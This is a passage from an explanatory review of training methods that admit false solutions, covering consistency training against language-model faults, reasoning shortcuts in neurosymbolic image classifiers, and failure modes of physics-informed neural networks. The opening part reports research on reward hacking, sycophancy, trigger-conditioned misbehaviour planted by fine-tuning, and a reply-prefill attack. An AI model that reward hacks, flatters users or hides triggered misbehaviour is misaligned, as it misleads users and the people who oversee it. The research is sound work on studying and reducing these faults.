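Five of Africa and Mani's seven training methods had the model write new answers, selected or revised those answers, and then trained the model on the results. The other two used pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a cue that tends to bring out the fault. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to answer the cued prompt as it answers the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's activations to match across the two prompts.

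| Fault | Runs in which it decreased, all seven methods | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani tested whether methods that select answers cause harm by selecting bad ones. Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers increases or reduces a fault depending on whether higher-scoring answers show it more or less often. In most cases the score made little difference to how often a fault appeared. In one experiment on reward hacking, the rate of cheating stayed between 47% and 56% whatever the score. Since reward hacking also fell without any selection, they conclude that the main cause is a change in the kind of text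 the model trains on.

Selection and revision did seem to matter for sycophancy. Training on the model's most likely answers, without selecting or revising them, changed it by only −0.7 points. Selecting the answer in which the model was most confident raised it by 4.2 points, and asking the model to improve its own draft raised it by 7.8. Selecting answers with a separate reward model gave the same general pattern, so the effect does not depend on a model judging itself.

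The starting model mattered more. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama, which had not been trained to act as assistants, while the average change in the versions trained to follow instructions was −0.2. The two largest models showed different patterns, including an increase in reward hacking, but Africa and Mani ran each only once.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues, including Africa (2026), found that similar training reduced many faults in ordinary chat models. One attack starts the model's reply with the opening words of a compliant answer, and BCT removed its effect completely across 50 versions. Another gives a model harmless biographical facts about a notorious person until the model adopts that person's identity. Training on facts about Hitler alone stopped this for 43 other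 figures. Methods that match internal states did badly in some tests. They worsened the distress a model displayed when users repeatedly rejected its answers, while BCT nearly eliminated it.

Gautam and colleagues also studied models fine-tuned on harmful data so that the models misbehaved only when given a particular instruction. They used BCT to train these models to respond to prompts with the instruction as they already did without it, and misbehaviour fell to nearly zero. The method worked because the models behaved well without the instruction, unlike Africa and Mani's sycophantic models, whose ordinary behaviour was not good.

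Consistency training also made Africa and Mani's models comply more with harmful requests, although nobody had targeted this behaviour. The models almost never complied before the training, but their average score on StrongREJECT, a test made of harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani recommend removing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards. They did not test models that deliberately deceive their trainers, but they expect deception to be coherent, like the sycophancy that consistency training strengthened.

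## Image classifiers taught by arithmetic and traffic rules

The solution sets in the last three sections were mostly too large to search. Some computer vision tasks are small enough for a program to list every answer the constraints allow, so people can see which wrong answers remain and what removes them.

These tasks come from *neurosymbolic learning*, which combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network labels the objects in an image, and the rules derive a conclusion from the labels. In the standard example, the network receives two images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and is trained only on the sum of the two digits. If the sum is 8, labeling the images "3" and "5" satisfies the constraint. The training data doesn't include the correct label for either image, so the labels are supervised only through the constraint.

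### Right sums from wrong digits

DeepProbLog, a widely used neurosymbolic method, computes the probability of a sum by adding up the probabilities of every pair of digit labels that gives it. For a sum of 3, the pairs are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Training raises this total regardless of which pairs contribute to it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes training data that contain only two pairs of digits, 0 with 6 and 2 with 8. A network can read the first pair as two 3s and the second as two 5s, getting both sums right while misidentifying every digit.

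In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a *reasoning shortcut* as a way of naming objects that earns the best possible training score but does not match their true names. Reasoning shortcuts are this field's form of coherent fabrication.

In one example, a car must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop and go correctly on every training image. If engineers then reused the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive at pedestrians because the network labels them as red lights.

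Marconato and colleagues measured the gap by scoring both the conclusions and the names with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100%. MNIST-EvenOdd is an addition task that uses only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. In BDD-OIA, a model answers 21 yes-or-no questions about a real driving scene, then chooses among four actions, such as stopping or turning left. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks are methods that penalise a network for breaking the rules.

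| Task and method | Score on the sum or action | Score on the names |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 85.1% | 0.1% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1% | 0.3% |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 71.4% | 39.4% |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the networks almost never classified a digit correctly. The dataset's 16 digit pairs allow a network to swap even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right, so a test on sums from the same pairs would not reveal the error.

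### Four things that decide how many shortcuts exist

Marconato and colleagues traced shortcuts to four factors: the rule, the combinations of objects in the training data, the training objective, and the architecture of the network. All four affect one count, the number of ways to rename the true combinations of objects so that, for every combination in the training data, the rule gives the same conclusion from the new names as from the true ones. This count is the size of the solution set for networks that always give the same combination the same names. One of these solutions is correct, and the rest are shortcuts.

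A rule can leave a network with many solutions even when the training data contain every combination and no errors. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) shows this for a network that reads three bits, each 0 or 1, and is trained only on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Four of the eight combinations are odd and four are even. The network can read each even combination as any of the four even ones, which gives 4⁴ possibilities, and the same holds for the odd ones, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions. By the same reasoning, a network that names two digits jointly could rename all 100 pairs in about 5 × 10⁷⁸ ways without getting a sum wrong.

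The architecture can remove nearly all of this freedom. If one network reads each digit separately, it must give the same digit the same name wherever it appears. Pairs of identical digits then determine every name, since two 4s must add up to 8 and only the name 4 does that. This leaves only one of the 5 × 10⁷⁸ renamings. Experiments by Marconato, Vergari and their colleagues agree with the count. They trained models on complete data until 30 had nearly perfect scores. When the models could name combinations jointly, between 83% and 100% of them learned a shortcut on the addition task, depending on the method, and all of them did on the three-bit task. When the architecture kept the names separate, none learned a shortcut on either task.

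Every result in the table above used that architecture, so the shortcuts there came from the missing pairs of digits. The researchers also changed the objective, requiring the network to be able to redraw the image from the names it gave the digits and some information about handwriting style, but the shortcuts remained. This requirement stops the network from giving two digits the same name, but it allows any exchange of names, and with this requirement alone the names still scored 0.1% or less on MNIST-EvenOdd. In the three-bit task, it reduces the 65,536 solutions to 4! × 4! = 576.

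A second rule of a different kind worked much better. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues used three pairs of digits and gave the networks the sum, the product, or both.

| What the trainers supplied | Names, DeepProbLog | Names, Semantic Loss | Names, Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Products | 37.6% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Both | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.3% |

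The sum s and product p of two numbers determine the numbers, which are the solutions of t² − st + p = 0. They don't determine the order, because swapping the numbers changes neither s nor p. A digit that occurs in several different pairs can determine the order.

### Four digits and two sums

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example. A network must label four images, one each of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, using each digit as a label once. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do this. The rules require the labels for the images of 0 and 3 to add up to 3, and the same goes for the images of 1 and 2.

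The image of 0 can take any of the four names, which fixes the name of the image of 3. The image of 1 can take either of the two remaining names, which fixes the last one. So 4 × 2 = 8 mappings satisfy both rules.

| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Left after the label "the image of 1 is a 1"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes (the true names) |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
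| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

One label leaves two possible mappings. The paper's introduction gives four, which would be correct if two images could share a name, but the list above and the paper's appendix both give two. A second label, that the image of 0 is a 0, leaves only the correct mapping. Labeling the image of 2 instead would not have helped, because the first label and the rule had already determined its name. No rule connects the images of 0 and 3 with the images of 1 and 2, so each pair needs its own label.

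Training with DeepProbLog or Semantic Loss pushes a network to settle on one mapping, even when eight fit equally well. Marconato and colleagues proved that for methods based on probability, any mixture of two perfect solutions is also perfect, so a network could in principle give (0, 3) and (3, 0) half the probability each. But DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss choose the name of each image independently. A network that gives 0 and 3 equal probability for each image will therefore produce 0 + 0 or 3 + 3 half the time, and the sum will be wrong. Takemura and colleagues cite van Krieken and colleagues (2025), who also criticize the independence assumption because it prevents such models from representing their uncertainty about combinations of names, which makes shortcuts harder to notice.

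### Why more rules of the same kind do not help

Takemura and colleagues give another example, in which the digits 0, 1 and 2 stand on a dial, so that 0 follows 2. The rules require the name given to the image of 1 to come right after the name given to the image of 0, and the name given to the image of 2 right after that. Three one-to-one mappings satisfy both rules: the true one (0, 1, 2) and the rotations (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1).

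Adding the remaining "next digit" rule, that the image of 0 follows the image of 2, would not eliminate any of the three mappings. They all satisfy every rule of the form "this digit is so many steps after that one", because a rotation moves all the names by the same amount and leaves the steps between them unchanged. On a dial with ten digits, the "next digit" rules would reduce 3,628,800 one-to-one mappings to ten, and further rules about steps would not remove any of those. A single label, such as "this image is a 0", would remove the nine wrong ones.

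If a symmetry turns one set of answers into another, any constraint unaffected by that symmetry either allows both sets or excludes both. Adding more such constraints therefore cannot single out one of the two. For the same reason, checks on negation could not distinguish a CCS probe from its reversal, and no test of linearity can distinguish a linear function from twice that function.

A constraint can break a symmetry only if it includes something that the symmetry changes, such as a particular value. In MNIST-Half, a task with the digits 0 to 4, one rule is that two images of 0 add up to 0. A classifier can satisfy this rule only by reading both images as 0, so the rule identifies the digit just as a label would.

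Takemura and colleagues tested whether a simpler check would be enough, namely that exchanging any two names in the true mapping breaks some rule. They proved that the rules pass this check if they leave only the true mapping, but rules that leave other mappings can pass it too. On the dial, every exchange of two names breaks a rule, but the rotations still satisfy all the rules. A trainer who relied on this check would wrongly conclude that the rules were sufficient.

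Shortcuts can also exist without any symmetry. The other three rules of MNIST-Half are 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. They fix the names of 0 and 1 and allow three sets of names for 2, 3 and 4: the true one, (3, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 2). The first wrong set gives 2 and 4 the same name, and the second gives 1 and 3 the same name, so no relabelling of the digits turns the truth into either. If no two digits can share a name, only the true set is left.

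### Counts for eight benchmarks

Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for any mapping other than the true one that satisfies the rules. They ran it on eight tasks from RSBench, a collection that Bortolotti and colleagues built in 2024 to study reasoning shortcuts. Four are arithmetic tasks with handwritten digits, CLE4EVR and Kandinsky involve patterns of shapes, and BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA involve driving. The search stopped at 10,000 mappings.

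When the program found shortcuts, a second program removed them. It picked a shortcut, chose an output that had the wrong name under that shortcut, and added the constraint "this output has its true name", repeating these steps until no shortcut was left. The last column shows how many constraints it added when names could repeat.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, names may repeat | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Constraints added |
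|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

Constraints can allow very few solutions without making the right one likely. The rules of MNIST-EvenOdd leave only 36 of the 10¹⁰ ways to name ten digits, and only 2 of 3,628,800 if each digit must get a different name. Yet the networks in the earlier experiment got almost all the names wrong, even when they had to be able to redraw the images.

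Each added constraint gives the true name of one output, so it is a label. In BDD-OIA, the program added 21 constraints for 21 outputs, so it labelled every output and the traffic rules saved no labelling. Its eight constraints for Kandinsky also labelled every output. Labelling randomly chosen outputs solved CLE4EVR in 80% of runs, with about seven labels for eight outputs, but failed on BDD-OIA.

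The failure on SDD-OIA is puzzling. Each step of the program labels a previously unlabelled output, so after at most 21 of the 100 steps allowed, every output has its true label and no shortcut can remain. Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure to weak rules that leave the outputs nearly unconstrained and to the difficulty of finding the smallest repair, but their program does not need the smallest repair. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the task itself, and the paper does not explain it.

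For the driving and shape tasks, Takemura and colleagues based the large counts on between two and eight artificial examples per task, written to represent its rules, instead of the real training data. Further examples can only remove mappings, so the counts are upper bounds on what the full data would allow, and a real training set for BDD-OIA might leave far fewer than 10,000. The count for Kandinsky may not be an upper bound, because they also cut the task from 18 outputs to 8, and the full version may have more shortcuts.

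### How hard the check is, and how many labels it takes

Deciding whether the rules leave only the true mapping is *coNP-complete*. This means that anyone can quickly confirm a shortcut once someone has found it, but nobody knows a method that always proves quickly that none exists. Takemura and colleagues showed this by translating logical formulas into naming tasks, so that each way of making a formula true becomes a shortcut. A fast test for shortcuts would therefore also be a fast test for whether a given formula can be true, and computer scientists doubt that such a test exists. Counting the shortcuts is at least as hard, and so is choosing the smallest repair from a fixed list of possible labels, each of which may cover several outputs.

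These results describe the worst case. On the eight benchmarks, searching for up to 10,000 mappings took about half a second or less. A trainer who only wants to know whether the rules are sufficient can stop at the first counterexample. A trainer who does not know the true names can have the program find one mapping that satisfies the rules, forbid it and look for another. If there is no other, the first one is correct, provided that the rules are. Repair, however, requires the true names.

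Takemura and colleagues also worked out limits on how many labels a trainer needs. With r possible names and k shortcuts, k + 1 mappings survive. Each label can split them into at most r groups, so telling them all apart takes at least logᵣ(k + 1) labels, rounded up. It takes at most one label for each output on which the surviving mappings disagree.

In the four-digit example, log₄ 8 is 1.5, so the trainer needs at least two labels and at most four. Two are enough if the trainer asks first about the image of 0, which removes six of the eight mappings, and then about the image of 1. A good general strategy is to ask next about the output that has the largest number of different names across the surviving mappings. This strategy never needs more labels than k or the number of disputed outputs, whichever is smaller. When the only names are "yes" and "no", more than 10,000 mappings require at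 least 14 labels, since 13 labels can distinguish only 8,192.

By this reasoning, a single label should be enough to determine all the names in MNIST-EvenOdd if the names are one-to-one. But when Marconato and colleagues added true names for some of the digits, the score on names stayed at 0.1% for DeepProbLog and 0.2% for Logic Tensor Networks, and reached only 21.5% for Semantic Loss. Also rewarding the models for using all the names equally often raised the first two to 88.0% and 98.6%, but Semantic Loss only to 41.5%.

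The count treats "the digit 4" as one item, so a label for it applies to every 4. But a network trains on thousands of different drawings of a 4, and it can learn the right name for the labelled drawings and keep the wrong name for the others if nothing in its training links the two groups.

On BDD-OIA, labels raised DeepProbLog's score on names from 39.4% to 60.5%, while its score on actions fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. Some of the labels were poor. In many scenes where turning left was correct, the annotators had marked the conditions for turning left as absent, and the models learned to do the same.

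### When one answer is left and training still misses it

A trainer can also add rules until only the true names satisfy them. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, did this with MNIST-Half. They added 0 + 2 = 2 to the four original rules, and in one version also 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 is enough, because it fixes the name of 2, and the original rules then fix 3 and 4. The table gives the share of digits that each method named correctly, averaged over ten runs. MatLP, Takemura and Inoue's own method, stores the rules in a matrix with a separate entry for each statement, such as "the first image is a 2".

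| Method | Four rules (three solutions) | With 0 + 2 = 2 (one solution) | With all three added rules (one solution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| NeurASP, rules listed pair by pair | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, rules written as a formula | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| MatLP | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |

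The 41% in the first column is the accuracy a shortcut would produce. Both wrong solutions classify 0 and 1 correctly and 2, 3 and 4 incorrectly, and 0 and 1 make up about two-fifths of the images. If one run had learned the correct solution, the average would have been about 47%, so all ten runs of these methods probably learned a shortcut.

The figures well below 41% have a different cause. Any set of names that satisfies the four rules gets 0 and 1 right, so networks that scored 0.2% or 19.1% cannot have satisfied the rules as written. A network would score about 19% by giving every image the same name. Takemura and Inoue suggest that Logic Tensor Networks and Semantic Loss satisfy the rules only in a softened form, in which a statement can be partly true, and that DeepProbLog has trouble leaving the first wrong solution it finds. If so, removing every shortcut from the rules does not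 guarantee that training reaches the one solution left. After the researchers added 0 + 2 = 2, NeurASP, which trains a network with the help of a logic solver, succeeded or failed depending on how they wrote the rules.

They also tested a rule for recognising the digit 6, which had no labels in the training data. The rule said that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never calling an upside-down image a 9, much as the model in the first section satisfied its rules by labelling every pair of sentences "neutral". The network trained with Semantic Loss never called an upside-down 6 a 9, and it recognised none of the 6s. Those trained with DeepProbLog and NeurASP also recognised none.

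Two methods did learn the missing digit. DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog, recognised 97.7% of the 6s, and MatLP recognised 92.3%. Both did much worse on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, with 56.6% and 42.4%. When the missing digit was a 9 instead, they recognised only 10.7% and 19.4%.

### Making one label count for many images

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's remedy addresses the gap between one label and thousands of drawings. Their network turns each image into a point, and the points for the labelled examples of a name are averaged into a *prototype*. The probability that a new image has a given name depends on how close its point is to that name's prototype:

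P(name c) = exp(−d_c²) / (sum of exp(−d²) over all the names)

where d_c is the distance to the prototype for c. With only two possible names and squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer name gets a probability of 88%. The network trains on the rules as before, but the prototypes now tie each unlabelled image to the labelled examples that it resembles.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia illustrate the difference with a photograph of a dog and a rule that connects dogs and cats with mammals, ducks with birds, and sharks with fish. In an ordinary network, the rule pushes on all four animal names about equally, so the outcome depends on chance. With prototypes, the push is about 2.0 on "dog", the nearest prototype, compared with 0.3 on "cat", 0.25 on "duck" and 0.0005 on "shark".

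With one labelled example for each name, DeepProbLog's score on names rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on a task with Kandinsky patterns. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report better names on BDD-OIA. Their theory assumes that all images of the same thing cluster around a single prototype, in which case a labelled example for every name leaves only the true solution. The rules could not have supplied this assumption, because it is a belief about images, that things which look alike should have the same name. A shortcut can return wherever the network measures similarity wrongly.

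### When the model learns the rule as well

These counts all assume that the model is given the rule. If it must learn both the names and the rule, it can swap the names 2 and 3 everywhere, learn an addition table with the same swap, and still get every sum right. The same works for any one-to-one renaming of the ten digits, so at least 3,628,800 solutions get every sum right even with complete data and a single network that reads each digit separately. Labelling every object in every possible input leaves only the intended names, but *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), which studies models of this kind, notes that so many labels may be prohibitively expensive.

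## Neural networks taught by the laws of physics

A law of motion relates all the moments of a movement to one another, so it seems to leave a network less freedom than a rule about sums or traffic lights. In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2016) trained small image networks on laws like this and used labels only to evaluate the results.

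### A thrown pillow, a walking man and two cartoon characters

In the first task, a network estimates the height of a thrown pillow from a single video frame. The constraint is that the heights over time form a parabola whose curvature is set by gravity. The loss for each run of five frames is the sum of the distances between the five predictions and the best-fitting parabola of that curvature.

A network that gives every frame the same height fails, because a flat line has the wrong curvature. Turning the heights upside down or stretching them fails for the same reason, so Stewart and Ermon needed no extra terms to rule out these outputs. They trained on 65 throws, and on new images the predicted heights had a correlation of 90.1% with the true ones, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on labels.

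The law doesn't determine each throw's starting height or speed. The network could get these from the images because it reads each frame separately with the same weights, so it must give similar pictures similar heights in every throw. Only the height that counts as zero stayed undetermined, and this doesn't affect a correlation.

The law also permits an error that Stewart and Ermon do not discuss. Without air resistance, a thrown object moves sideways at constant speed. Adding a multiple of its horizontal position to its height therefore changes the apparent starting height and speed but not the curvature, so a network that measured height along a tilted axis would still satisfy the law on every throw. The high correlation suggests that any tilt was small, but the loss did not penalize tilt.

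The second task was to find the horizontal position of a person walking at constant speed, so the predictions for five frames must lie on a straight line over time. If the true positions lie on a line, they still do when multiplied by any number λ and shifted by any number C. With λ = 0, every image gets the same position, and the network always learned this solution unless something prevented it. Stewart and Ermon added a reward for predictions that vary within a sequence. That reward alone would push λ towards infinity, so they also penalised positions outside the range 0 to 10.

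With both terms, the correlation with the true positions was 95.4%, compared with 80.5% for a network trained on labels, which had overfitted its 11 short recordings. But Stewart and Ermon fitted the best scale and shift to each recording before computing the correlation, so the network could have used a different scale, or even the opposite direction, from one scene to the next without lowering the score.

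The third task used images of up to four video-game characters, in which Mario always appears if Peach does. One network detects Peach and another detects Mario. This rule permits three pairs of answers: both, Mario alone, or neither. Always answering "both" would satisfy the rule, so Stewart and Ermon added three terms to the training objective. One rewards giving the same answer when the image is flipped, another rewards answers that vary between images, and the third is meant to spread the answers over the permitted pairs.

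These terms still allowed a false solution that swaps "Mario alone" with "neither". To exclude it, the researchers made each network decide from one small region of the image, and kept the Mario network away from the region where the other had found Peach. A network can recognise Mario from one region, but it would have to check the whole image to establish that he is absent. The trained networks then described the 128 test images correctly. Removing any of the three added terms made training fail. The researchers chose these terms and restrictions knowing what a right answer looked like.

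### Networks that solve equations

*Physics-informed neural networks*, which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced in 2019, are trained to solve equations that express physical laws. The network takes a time, and often a position, and outputs the value of some quantity there, such as the speed of a fluid. The law is a differential equation, which relates the quantity to its rates of change, and software can compute those rates exactly from the network's weights. The *residual* is the difference between the two sides of the equation, and it is zero wherever the network's output satisfies the equation. The training loss adds the average squared residual at chosen points, called *collocation points*, to the squared error at the starting time and at the edges of the region.

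Take the equation y′ = y − y³, where y′ is the rate at which y changes, with the starting value y(0) = 0.01. The equation alone has a different solution for every starting value, but the starting value leaves only one:

y(t) = 1 / √(1 + 9999·e^(−2t))

The solution climbs slowly at first, to 0.07 at t = 2, then reaches 0.48 at t = 4 and 0.97 at t = 6, and approaches 1. The constant y = 0 also satisfies the equation, because both sides are zero. It is an unstable *fixed point*, meaning that a system starting exactly there stays there, but the smallest deviation grows. As an answer to this problem, y = 0 is completely wrong after the first few moments, but its residual is zero and its squared initial error is 0.01² = 0.0001.

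The true solution has a loss of exactly 0, which is only 0.0001 lower than the loss of the constant 0. A finite network can only approximate the true curve. If the best approximation that training finds has an average squared residual above 0.0001, the constant 0 has a lower loss.

The loss is a *soft constraint*, which penalises violations but lets the network accept one to reduce another. A *hard constraint* makes the violation impossible. For example, the network can output 0.01 + t·N(t), where N is the part that it learns, so that the value at t = 0 is always 0.01. False solutions are still possible because the equation itself remains a soft constraint. The false curve 0.01·e^(−t) starts at the right value but decays to 0 when it should grow. Its residual is about −0.02·e^(−t), and the average squared residual over ten units of time is about 0.00002. For a small starting value y₀ and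 a long time T, this average is about 2y₀²/T. False solutions like this one therefore have a lower loss when the start is close to the fixed point and when the simulation is long.

Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, found both trends in experiments on this equation. They built in the starting value as a hard constraint and trained 100 networks for every setting, each with different random weights. They counted a run as successful if its error relative to the true solution was below 15%. With T = 2.5, every network succeeded. With T = 5 and a starting value of 0.01, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the network's size and activation function. With T = 7.5, no combination of network and starting value had a success rate above 14%.

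To check that the networks could represent the true solution, Rohrhofer and colleagues gave some of them ten correct values for the first half of training, then trained them on the equation alone. These networks learned the true curve and kept it. But for starting values close to zero, networks trained without the ten values learned a false curve and reached a lower loss than those that had learned the true one. In that case, a better optimiser would only find the false curve more reliably.

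The same happened in a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, where the true flow sheds a regular series of vortices. A network given correct data for half of the first cycle then predicted a steady flow with no vortices. Its residual loss was 0.000083, lower than the 0.00021 of a network trained on correct data for all three cycles.

### When the right answer cannot spread

In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) studied the convection equation, which describes a pattern moving at a constant speed β. They started with a sine wave, so the exact solution is sin(x − βt). The function that is 0 everywhere also satisfies the equation, and only the starting wave rules it out. They ran each setting at least ten times. Above β = 10, the networks matched the wave near the start but not later, and the average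 error approached 100%.

They then trained the same network on a low speed and raised the speed in steps, starting each stage from the weights of the previous stage.

| Speed β | Error, ordinary training | Error, speed raised in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

The network was therefore large enough to represent the solution. Krishnapriyan and colleagues attributed the failure to the soft constraint, which makes the loss difficult to minimise. They also tried *time marching*, in which a network learns the solution over a short stretch of time and its final values become the starting values for the next stretch. On an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, this reduced errors from 51–96% to 1.2–2.4%. Time marching makes training more like a conventional numerical solver, which calculates each moment from the one before.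 Such a solver can't jump to the fixed point in the example above, because each small step from 0.01 takes it further away. But with time marching, an error at the end of one stretch carries over into the next.

*Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (Daw, Bu and colleagues, 2022) attributes these results to how information spreads during training. The network receives correct values only at the start and the edges, and these must spread to the interior. If interior points settle on a trivial solution first, that solution spreads to neighbouring points instead. At β = 50, the residual loss fell steadily while the error stayed flat. The residual was small in both the correct and trivial regions, but very large in a narrow strip between them. This unevenness is a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the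 correct solution.

Their remedy keeps the collocation points where the residual is above average and replaces the others with new random points, so that points gather in the strip until training resolves it. *ProPINN* (2025) instead changes the network so that it learns neighbouring points together, and reports a 46% relative improvement on standard tests.

Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, penalise the false solution directly. Their penalty applies where the network's output barely changes and a small deviation would grow under the equation. For y′ = y − y³, a small deviation grows at a rate of 1 − 3y², which is 1 at y = 0 and −2 at y = 1, so the penalty applies to an output that stays at 0 but not to one that stays at 1. For an output that stays at 0, the penalty begins at 0.5, about 5,000 times the constant solution's loss of 0.0001 in the example, and fades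 out halfway through training.

The tests covered starting values from 0.1 to 0.5 and times from 11 to 15, with ten networks for each of the 25 combinations. Ordinary training succeeded for at most one of the ten networks in any combination, while training with the penalty succeeded every time. On a second system, the Duffing oscillator, the penalty raised the success rate only from 30% to 70% in a test with random starting values. The penalty also depends on knowing that the true solution doesn't rest at an unstable point. If y started at exactly 0, the constant solution would be correct and the penalty would push the network away from it.

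### Equations that hold only where someone checks

In these examples, only one solution exactly satisfies the equation and the starting value, but the soft penalty makes a false one nearly as good and easier to reach. A different fault arises because training checks the equation only at the collocation points. Suppose the points are t = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. A smooth curve can follow the true solution past t = 0.1, drop to 0 before t = 0.2 and stay there. It starts at the right value and obeys the equation at every checked point, so its loss is exactly 0. Many curves meet these constraints, and a perfect optimiser could return any of them.

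Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, argue that overfitting is the main cause of the known failures. They plotted the residual of failed networks and found that it dipped at the collocation points, where the networks were trained, and was large between them. When a network failed, its loss fell on these training points but stayed high at about 10,000 random points it had not trained on. This held-out check needs no correct answers, and structural biologists set aside some of their measurements for a similar purpose.

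Their remedy adds a penalty on how steeply the residual changes around each point. A residual that is zero and flat at a point stays small nearby, so each check also constrains the area around its point. The table compares this with ordinary training, both in 64-bit arithmetic.

| Equation | Points, ordinary | Error, ordinary | Points, with slope penalty | Error, with slope penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
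| Convection | 10,403 | 0.72% | 800 | 0.0005% |
| Reaction | 10,403 | 5.0% | 456 | 0.003% |
| Wave | 10,504 | 0.81% | 444 | 0.04% |
| Allen–Cahn (separation of two materials) | 10,504 | 5.5% | 4,396 | 0.04% |

The number of checks alone cannot explain these results. Andersen and Matsubara's network has about 50,000 adjustable weights, so even with 10,000 checked points, it could satisfy the equation at those points and violate it elsewhere. Networks tend to produce smooth curves, and the slope penalty strengthens this tendency.

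Overfitting also can't explain every failure. Babic and colleagues drew 1,024 new random points at every step of training, so their networks had no fixed set to memorise, and ordinary training still failed almost every time. A held-out check would miss this kind of failure too, because the false curve 0.01·e^(−t) has a tiny residual at every moment.

### The dispute over precision

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, attribute the false solutions to low numerical precision. Machine-learning software usually stores numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits, while 64 bits give about sixteen. The usual training algorithm for these networks, L-BFGS, stops when its steps barely reduce the loss. Xu and colleagues argue that with 32 bits it stops too early, because the true solution's loss is only slightly lower than the false one's and rounding hides the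 difference.

Researchers trained 2,000 networks on the convection equation in 32-bit precision, each starting from different random weights, and all of them failed. They then took a failed network, switched to 64-bit precision and continued training. The loss fell only slightly further, but the error dropped steeply. They interpret the false solution as a stage on the way to the true one. With 64-bit precision, ordinary networks solved all four test equations.

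Andersen and Matsubara found that a 64-bit network solved the wave equation with 10,201 points inside the region but failed with 144, and that the slope penalty made it succeed again. More precision helps a network reach the lowest loss, but with few points a false solution can also have the lowest loss.

*Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, August 2026) compared precision with a remedy that processes short sequences of moments together. Overlapping sequences give separate predictions for the same moment, and an *alignment* term in the loss pushes these predictions to agree. He and Yuan defined success as an error below 5% before running most of the tests. The table also counts successes under the looser 15% limit that Rohrhofer and colleagues used. Each entry is out of five runs.

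| Method | Convection, under 5% | Convection, under 15% | Reaction, under 5% | Reaction, under 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 32 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary network, 64 bits | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sequence network without alignment, 32 bits | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sequence network without alignment, 64 bits | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
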